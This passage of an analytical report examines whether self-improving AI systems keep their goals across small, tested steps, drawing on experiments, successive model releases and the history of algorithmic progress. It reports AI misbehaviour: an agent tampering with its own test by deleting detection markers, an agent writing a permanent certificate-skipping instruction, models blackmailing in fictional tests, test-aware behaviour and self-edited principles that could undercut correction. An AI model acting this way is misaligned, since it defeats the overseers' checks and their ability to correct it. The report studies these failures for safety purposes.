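The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with programming tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started it with one coding agent, which consisted of a language model and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The model's weights stayed fixed, and only the code changed. Each round went as follows:

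1. The system picked a version from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That version studied records of its own test results, proposed an improvement and wrote it into a copy of its code.
3. The new version took a programming test.
4. If it ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if its score had fallen.

After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50 percent of a set of real software problems, up from 20 percent. On a second test covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs and a procedure for reviewing their own work.

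Test scores influence which version the system develops next, but a low score does not rule a version out. The system can therefore reach a good design through a worse one. This would be necessary if, for example, a new kind of memory helped only when combined with a new training method. The system did better than a control that always modified its latest version. That control most closely matches the series from V0 to Vn, so a developer who insists on a single line of improvements may make slower progress. Because the archive branches like a family tree, the experiment's 80 rounds produced lines of fewer than 80 successive changes.

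*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine called the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Its creators found that a version's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so they judged each version by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose version A scores 45 percent but its descendants average 35, while version B scores 40 percent and its descendants average 50. All else being equal, the Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to favour A, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B. A might, for instance, have gained its extra points through a shortcut that makes its code harder to improve.

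The same could be true of safety. A version might pass every safety test and still have a feature that makes its descendants more likely to fail. Checking one step can't detect this directly, but developers could build a few generations of descendants in isolation and test them too.

A self-modifying agent can also tamper with the test. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, described such a case in 2025. Researchers had asked the system to reduce how often agents falsely claimed to have used a tool. One version scored high by removing the markers they used to detect these claims. The researchers found out because they had kept a record of every change.

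A flaw can also remain after its cause is gone. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent modifies both a second agent and its own method of making improvements. Some test tasks involved websites whose security certificates a program would normally reject. In response, the first agent added a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for unrelated, harmless tasks. They still did so after further rounds on a clean set of tests, which rewarded working code and so gave the system no reason to remove the instruction.

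### Limits on drift and selection for safety

*SAHOO* describes a system that worked on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering, with up to 20 cycles of improvement on each. After every cycle, the system computed a drift score from changes in meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical patterns, and it stopped if the score passed 0.44. The average score was 0.335. Quality rose by about 18 percent in programming, 17 percent in mathematics and 4 percent in truthfulness.

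These results are much less relevant to self-modification than they appear, because each cycle revises the answer to one task and leaves the model, Qwen3-8B, unchanged. The drift score therefore measures changes in an answer, not in a system's goals, and correcting a wrong first answer raises it. The system also stops any run that passes the limit, so an average below the limit is almost guaranteed.

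Drift stayed flat or fell within 121 tasks and rose within 68 (36 percent), and the average trend was slightly upward. The system also broke its truthfulness rules 170 times, most often by making things up, although its average drift score on those tasks was well below the limit.

Some of the reported figures contradict one another. *SAHOO* gives the share of tasks that settled on a final answer as 27.5, 91.5 and 91.0 percent in different places. The 27.5 percent figure appears with the count "173 of 189", which is 91.5 percent. *SAHOO* also reports results for 3,780 cycles, exactly 20 for each of the 189 tasks, even though most tasks supposedly settled after eight or nine cycles. At most, the experiment shows that a system can monitor its revisions automatically.

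A more encouraging experiment used safety tests to choose between changes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten known faults, including deception and flattery, out of a smaller model. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and used the scores to guide its next attempt. The best methods greatly reduced the faults and largely preserved the model's abilities. They also worked on a safety test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, produced less effective methods.

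So repeated changes can make a model safer when the process selects for safety. But the agents were improving another model, not themselves, and they worked on faults that public tests already measure. A self-improving system may drift in a way that nobody has written a test for.

### Systems that rewrite their own standards

When a check compares each version with a written standard, the result depends on who can edit the standard. Liu and colleagues ran agents for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that stores an agent's basic instructions in a file the agent can edit. Some agents rewrote this file extensively in response to what they read, while others barely changed it. Agents that started with strict safety instructions mostly kept them unchanged.

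The researchers then gave four models the file that one agent had rewritten, and tested each model on 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. All four obeyed fewer of these instructions than they had with the original file. Qwen3-32B improved the most, going from 16 of the 30 pages to 10, while two models improved by only one page each. Liu and colleagues attributed the improvement to how much Moltbook's users talked about security. By their count, 38 percent of the most popular posts concerned safety or attacks. Agents on a forum whose users admired recklessness might have come to obey more malicious instructions.

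In *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?* (2026), the technology writer Naam gave models more direct control over their standards by letting them edit the documents that define their guiding principles. Every model added rules to make itself more honest and to protect people from harm more diligently. Every model also put the wellbeing of users and society above that of the company that created it. Naam called the experiment "surprisingly positive".

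The edits are evidence about which principles the models endorse when asked, but a model might not follow a rule it wrote. Because the edits share a direction, they can also add up over further rounds. Many people would welcome a rule that puts society above the developer, but it could also give a model grounds to refuse a correction from the developer. Corrigibility would then weaken through edits that looked like ethical improvements.

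When a model grades its own training, as in Zhong's experiment, separate runs can change it in different ways. Before the 600 training steps, the model always identified itself correctly as Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Afterwards, some versions said they were other models, one said it was the Guardian Angel of China, and another had learned to announce that its answers deserved full marks. Each version had become its own standard for grading, so nothing brought the runs back to where they had started or closer to one another.

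### Keeping the original data

Experiments on model collapse offer the clearest comparison of reference points. In these experiments, each generation of a model learns from text or images that earlier generations produced. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on the previous generation's output. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

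Rare behaviour disappears first. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's outputs is a refusal of a certain kind of disguised request. If the next generation learns from a sample of 1,000 outputs, the chance that the sample contains no such refusal is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Once a generation has lost the behaviour, later generations have no examples to learn it from.

Developers can greatly slow this process by keeping the original data. Shumailov and colleagues found that the model deteriorated much less when 10 percent of the original data remained in every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested models that generate text, images or molecules. The models got steadily worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed stable when it was added to all the earlier data.

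The assistant with the $500 spending limit shows why. Suppose each generation estimates the limit from a batch of examples, and each batch contains a random error of about $1.

- **Replacement.** Each generation learns only from the previous one's output, so every new error shifts the estimate by its full $1. After 100 generations, the estimate is typically $10 from the original.
- **Accumulation.** Each generation learns from all the batches so far. The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its error shifts the estimate by only 1/n of a dollar.

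To find the typical distance under accumulation, square the shifts, add them and take the square root:

√(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...) = √(π²/6) ≈ 1.28

The estimate therefore typically stays within about $1.28 of the original, no matter how many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a limit of the same form for linear regression, which fits a line to data.

When data accumulates across generations, the hundredth generation has to learn from 100 times as much data as the first. Kazdan and colleagues, in *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), tested a version in which each generation trains on a fixed-size random sample of everything accumulated so far. The original data made up a shrinking share of the sample, and the models deteriorated slowly. A developer with a fixed budget could instead reserve part of every training round for original data.

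These experiments measured how well each generation reproduced the original data, not whether it kept its goals, and a self-improving AI has to learn things its original data does not contain. The method should transfer best to behaviour that developers want to keep unchanged, such as asking before deleting a file. Developers could include the same examples of asking in every round of training while the rest of the data changes. These examples would not cover new abilities. The over-cautious agents in Zhao and colleagues' experiment also suggest that too many examples of holding back could make an assistant ask unnecessarily.

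## The record of successive released models

The large AI developers already produce something like the series from V0 to Vn through iterative deployment, and each model increasingly helps to build the next. The releases are therefore an unplanned test of the small-step proposal, with much more capable systems than most of the experiments used. But developers change many things at once, publish only some of what they measure, and usually show outsiders only the candidates they accepted.

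### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned how much the survey meant, asking how Anthropic had worded the question and how long people had spent answering it.

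Writing code is only part of building a model. Anthropic also tracked how well Claude did at work that requires more judgement:

| Task | Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a small training program run faster | Average speed-up | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
| Solve open-ended coding problems | Success rate | About 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
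| Suggest the next step in a research session | Suggestions judged better than the researcher's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

The last row favors Claude because Anthropic chose 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was judged better only about 20 percent of the time. Claude was also the judge in the last two rows, so a mistake that both the judge and the model it was grading failed to notice would not lower the score.

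In another project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

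In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. By that account, people still led most of the work.

Claude also does some of the checking. An automated reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chat service. Human review has become a bottleneck, and the more AI speeds up the rest of the work, the more a developer gains by checking less. If review takes 20 percent of a team's time and AI makes everything else ten times faster, the same work takes 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time. Halving the review would have made the team 11 percent faster before the AI speedup, but makes it 56 percent faster afterward.

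### An outside estimate of the acceleration

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The public part of METR's estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other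 causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Even the public figure depends on models that outsiders cannot use. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump.

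If progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated the amount as follows:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
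2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work done, so the researchers have to do 2² to 3², or four to nine, times as much.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace, the researchers may now need to do about ten times as much.

Cotra called the estimate very uncertain, though it is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. The doubling alone means that a developer following the small-step proposal must either take steps twice as large on its old release schedule or keep its steps the same size and have half as long to check each one.

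Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this situation, which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

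A precise threshold thus left much open to interpretation when measurements came close to it, and the company interpreting the result would also have to act on it.

### The same attacks on older and newer models

Few studies have run the same safety test on successive releases. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of four developers. Twenty-six professional red teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour, wrote 726 prompts asking for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half the prompts were text only and half included an image. Annotators rated how harmful each answer was without knowing which model had written it. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

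| Developer | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, 19% | GPT-5, 27% | +8 points |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 19% | +10 points |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B, 62% | Pixtral Large, 55% | −7 points |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus, 39% | Qwen Omni, 34% | −5 points |

The changes that Ford and colleagues wrote as percentages are actually percentage points. In relative terms, the success rate rose by about 42 percent for OpenAI's models and more than doubled for Anthropic's, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had the lowest rate of the four newer models.

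The averages combine changes in opposite directions. Text-only attacks worked 26 percent of the time on GPT-5, compared with 30 percent on GPT-4o, so a developer who tested only text would have seen a slight improvement. Attacks with an image worked three times as often on GPT-5, 27 percent of the time compared with 9.

The size of the changes is uncertain. The paper's main text gives success rates of about 4 to 7 percent for GPT-4o and below 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.5, much lower than the appendix figures in the table. By the lower figures, both families got considerably worse, and Qwen's improvement disappears. Ford and colleagues also used 17 annotators for the older models and 12 for the newer ones. If the second panel was stricter, that could explain some of the increases.

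It is also unclear whether the models' goals changed. This test counts a refusal as harmless, and the newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often. Their developers may have wanted fewer refusals, since a model that refuses too much is less useful, and may have accepted some extra harmful answers in return. But an unintended loss of caution would produce the same scores.

The study covers only two models from each developer, so it cannshow whether such changes accumulate over successive releases. Pixtral Large is also better described as a larger model in the same family as Pixtral 12B than as a later generation of it. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that each release is at least as safe as the last on every measure.

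### An update that passed its checks

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI said it had not announced the update because it expected the update to be fairly subtle. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

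A small change in how much each signal counts can reverse what training favours. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 3 points ahead. If user ratings make up 20 percent of the total, the frank answer scores 0.2 points higher overall (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3). If they make up 30 percent, it scores 0.2 points lower.

The candidate did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and the trial could not have shown whether the model flattered users too much, because people tend to like being flattered. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores against a vague impression, and it chose to release the model.

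The update was a small step that changed behaviour a great deal and got past the checks. It shows the value of being able to restore an earlier version. OpenAI began doing so three days after the release and finished in about a day. The new model had no control over the rollback, so Salib's worry that a changed successor would refuse to be undone did not arise. The fault was also easy to see, since users soon began posting examples. A slight increase in willingness to deceive developers would not have been so visible.

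OpenAI later said it would test for flattery and would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its scores were good. This improves the check for the next version, but the gaps in the earlier check became clear only after a released model failed in public.

### One developer's safety documents

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and the results of safety tests. Alignment scores are difficult to compare from card to card because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In the automated audits described in Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved much less than earlier Claude models, but it often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal signals linked to recognising tests, it misbehaved somewhat more.

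A developer can respond by making the test more realistic, but the new score is then not comparable with the old ones unless the developer also runs the earlier models on the new test. The comparison is still imperfect if the newer model is better at recognising both versions of the test.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports provide an outside view of several model generations, though they too do not use the same measure throughout. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), considers whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low, and that this assessment would also apply to future models within a certain scope, so some successors would not need an entirely new one.

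The later reviews concerned the risk of AI automating research and development. Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, as very low. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the risk from the July models had been low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

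The reviews show that an outside reviewer with access to private data can disagree with a developer about whether a step has passed its check. They are not evidence that Claude's goals drifted, because a model can be safe even when the argument for its safety is weak. Outside access to private data is unusual. Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most of what the public knows about these systems and their risks comes from the companies themselves.

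### What people did between versions

Much of the stability in the record comes from people, who decided how each model should behave, looked for faults in it and designed new training to remove them. For example, after some earlier Claude models resorted to blackmail in fictional tests, Anthropic's researchers found training data that nearly eliminated the behaviour. Because the record covers only models that people kept repairing, it can't show how far models would drift if they judged and repaired one another.

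Developers also often train a new generation from scratch instead of editing the old one. The experiments on owl-loving teachers suggest that such a model probably inherits few of its predecessor's hidden traits, good or bad. It may still learn from its predecessor's writing, or from scores the predecessor gave, but it gets most of its intended character from the developer's data and instructions. If it behaves like the old model, this mainly shows that the developer can produce similar behaviour twice. Updates to an existing model, like the one to GPT-4o, are closer to the small-step proposal.

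The number of generations is also small. If a developer released ten models and none failed catastrophically, it could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the risk per release is below about 26 percent, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Despite its own record, Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors".

### Proposed limits on the size and pace of steps

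In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI developers to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After training a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a shorter, experimental version of this rule. The commitment, as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), covers only research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. Anthropic could therefore use the new model for other work during the wait and learn from its mistakes.

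Waiting before using a new model for research gives developers time to find its faults before it can pass them on, and it delays progress by less than the length of the wait. Suppose research goes ten times as fast with the new model as with people alone, and eight times as fast with the old one. During a 60-day wait, the developer would complete 480 days' worth of human research with the old model, instead of 600 with the new one. The new model could then make up the missing 120 days' worth in 12 days.

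*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found a similar effect in a detailed model of AI progress. Waiting 60 days after every new frontier model delayed superintelligence by about four months in total, and waiting 14 days delayed it by 37 days. Häggström thought the 14-day commitment was hopelessly inadequate. Even with six more generations before superintelligence, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

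In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, whereas Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

A two-week wait may be enough to find a fault as obvious as GPT-4o's flattery, but probably not one that appears only after months of work or once in a million tasks. The rule also needs a reference point. If only a much stronger model triggers the wait, and developers compare each model with the previous one, ten successive gains of 5 percent would never trigger it, although they compound to 63 percent. Comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait would prevent this.

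OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting the steps themselves. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and they could raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested defining the limit by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10. If it improves to 1 in 8, its perplexity falls to 8. An agreement could bar developers from going below a set perplexity without further safeguards. Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number that changes smoothly as models improve, whereas many benchmarks stop being informative once models solve nearly all their tasks.

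In December 2026, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic (not the Kaplan who measured drift after training on medical advice) published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but raised three objections. Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, and developers could easily manipulate it. A limit on it would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. The last objection is especially serious for goal preservation because reinforcement learning can also teach a model to please its grader, so a limit meant to keep steps small might encourage training that changes goals.

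A limit on perplexity would also allow any change in goals that left text prediction the same. Like the size of an edit to the weights, perplexity is weak evidence of whether a successor has kept the old version's goals.

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a security policy nonprofit, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, which kinds of development need limits at all, and which call for stronger safeguards. Neither a waiting period nor a perplexity limit distinguishes between the two kinds of development. A model that writes code for engineers to review has the same perplexity as an identical copy that trains its own successor without supervision.

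## The record of how AI systems have been improved

Limiting the size of each step would slow developers only a little if AI has mostly improved through small changes, but much more if the largest gains came from a few redesigns.

A change that greatly improves capability is not necessarily hard to check. Developers can still run every old test after training the same network for longer, even if its score doubles. But if they replace its architecture, their methods for interpreting the old network may no longer work, even if the score stays the same. Most historical studies measure only the gains, so they can show how much redesigns contributed but not whether anyone could have checked them.

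### Taking innovations out one at a time

The research group Epoch AI studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Its paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight to nine months, which adds up to an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the innovations that produced this gain.

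Researchers measured each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the computing power needed for the same result. They took a small modern transformer, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to reach the same score. Most components, such as the optimizer (the rule for updating weights) and the method for tracking word order, had a gain of less than two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, but all the changes together, including the switch to the transformer, made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient.

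Even with an allowance for innovations the researchers could not test, the total gain at this small scale stayed below a factor of 100. They therefore trained models of several sizes to see whether any innovation became more valuable with scale, and found that the transformer did. The LSTM, the architecture it replaced, reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When the researchers extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the factor was 352, even for an early form of transformer.

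The other innovation that mattered more at scale was a correction to how developers divide computing power between a larger model and more data. In 2020, the advice was to put most of any increase into a larger model. Research in 2022 found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule called Chinchilla scaling. A developer with 100 times the computing power should therefore use a model about ten times larger and about ten times as much text.

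| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the smaller changes | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

(The gains multiply, so the shares are of the logarithm. On that scale a gain of 100 times counts twice as much as a gain of ten.)

The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so the 2023 figures are extrapolated far beyond what was tested. The two large innovations still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference between the architectures by 25 percent in either direction. But someone might find better settings for large LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale up, and the experiments did not test improvements in data. The total is also smaller than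 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

If the estimate is roughly right, one redesign contributed more than all the other innovations combined, but much of its benefit came later, as developers trained larger and larger transformers. Developers could therefore make such a switch while models are small and mistakes do little harm, then scale up in steps and test each one. Recognising which switch to make is difficult. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an innovation can appear to help little at small scale, or even reduce performance there, and still become useful at larger scale. A rule that accepts only proven improvements would reject such an innovation when it was tested on small models.

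Chinchilla scaling brought a large gain without any such difficulty, because developers can shift the balance between model size and training data as gradually as they like and keep using their old tests. The transformer is harder to judge. Researchers could compare its abilities with those of the earlier architecture, because scores for predicting text apply equally well to both. But nobody in 2017 was trying to preserve a language model's goals, so we can't tell whether a check on goals would have kept working after the switch.

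### How the measure changes the answer

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the transformer brought a gain of between 3 and 46 times, but accounts for only somewhat more than 10 percent of all algorithmic progress. Byrnes explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* how this small share can be consistent with the much larger one that Gundlach and colleagues found. Suppose the transformer is twice as efficient as the LSTM in the small models of 2018 and 20 times as efficient in the large models of 2025. Developers switch to it in 2018 and then make their models bigger without improving the algorithm. A method that estimates progress by date will still show a further tenfold gain, spread smoothly between 2018 and 2025.

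The same problem affects estimates based on general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single scale and relates capability to computing power by a straight line:

capability = k × log(computing power) + b

Its main estimate assumes that innovations change only b, which gives every developer the same number of extra points. If an innovation instead raises k, the benefit grows with computing power, and no single number describes how much algorithms have improved.

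The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers.

Measures of efficiency in predicting text also leave out much of what developers do. Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, about 600 times less than GPT-2 did. Byrnes's guess at the breakdown was:

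- 6 times from cheaper hardware
- 5 times from better learning algorithms
- 2.5 times from tuning the software to the hardware
- 8 times from better data

On this guess, better data contributed more than better algorithms did, and developers can add data in portions of any size.

Small improvements can also add up. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports Amodei as saying that frontier developers often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold, and once in a while tenfold. Thirteen 1.2-fold improvements multiply to slightly more than tenfold. Byrnes suspects that such figures count some gains twice. If a company buys more chips and its engineers then work to use them as efficiently as the old ones, the same progress may be counted under both hardware and algorithms. Byrnes put the gains in the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer,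 at less than tenfold.

A reply to Byrnes, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, argues that this estimate is too low. It lists many recent innovations, including the Muon optimizer, which it credits with a gain of about 2 times on its own, and compares published model families to show a gain of more than 10 times on a test of common sense. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher estimate. It finds that the computing power needed to train a model to a given score on a broad index of abilities halves every two months.

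Redesigns look most important when researchers measure how efficiently large models learn to predict text. They look less important when researchers measure useful work, which also improves with better data and further training after that stage.

### Sudden jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, looked for abrupt progress in other fields. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. If the largest ships had been growing by 10 tons a year and a new ship was 1,000 tons larger than any before it, that would be a jump of 100 years.

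*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported that ten events across 37 technological trends had clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. The true frequency is probably lower, because AI Impacts (2015) chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* put the default chance of a large jump quite low and found the arguments that AI would be different unconvincing, though not decisively so.

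These studies support small steps only in that most technologies improve gradually on the measures people care about. They do not show that sudden changes are hard to check. A surveyor can measure a new ship even if it is much larger than the last one, and a gradual change in a network's goals might escape every test.

### Training models to reason

Reasoning training is the clearest recent example of a large gain from a new method. OpenAI's o1, which probably started from GPT-4o, learned by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's models and estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much computing power in its initial training to match o1 on a test of difficult science questions. Estimates for Anthropic's Claude models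 ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central figure of about 10.

About half of the gain, a factor of roughly three, came from the training, and the other half came from letting the model think for longer. The benefit was large in mathematics, where a program can easily check an answer, and small in tasks such as guessing where someone took a photograph. Epoch AI thought the gain might exceed the gain from the transformer on these tests, which is another sign of how much such comparisons depend on the measure.

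The new method also coincided with faster progress overall. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its capability index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

Reasoning training makes many small updates to an existing model and did not require a new architecture. Developers can pause at any point, test the model and return to an earlier version, so they can divide even this large gain into steps. But the old tests do not cover everything the finished model does. In Kaplan's experiment with harmful medical advice, for example, one model looked much safer when it reasoned than when it answered at once. The first version had no reasoning mode to compare with, so developers have to add tests along the way.

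### What continuity cost OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five is a well-documented attempt to keep improving one network instead of starting again. It plays Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained it for ten months, from June 2018 to April 2019, by having it play against itself and its earlier versions.

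During that time the developers wanted to enlarge the network, give it more information and more possible actions, and keep up with new versions of the game. Retraining it after every change would have taken far too long. Instead they used a process they called surgery, in which they converted the old network into one with the new shape that played equally well, then continued training. They did this more than twenty times, about once every two weeks, and many other attempts failed.

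How closely the new network matched the old one depended on the change:

- **New information.** When the developers added inputs for the times at which certain creatures and items would appear, they set the weights on those inputs to zero, so the network played exactly as before until training found a use for them.
- **A larger memory.** They doubled the network's central layer from 2,048 to 4,096 units. This layer feeds back into itself, so they could not keep the output exactly the same and still let the new units learn different things. They gave the new connections small random weights, choosing the largest that did not noticeably lower the system's skill rating.
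- **New actions.** A fixed script had decided when to pay to bring a dead hero back into the game. When the network suddenly took over this decision, it made worse choices than the script, and it began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused the action. The developers therefore introduced the new action in a few games at first and slowly extended it to all of them. If the skill rating fell, they went back and tried again more slowly.

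The procedure for new actions is very close to the small-step proposal, with a gradual change, a test and a way to undo the change. However, the test measured skill, so it could not have shown whether the system had started to win in a different way.

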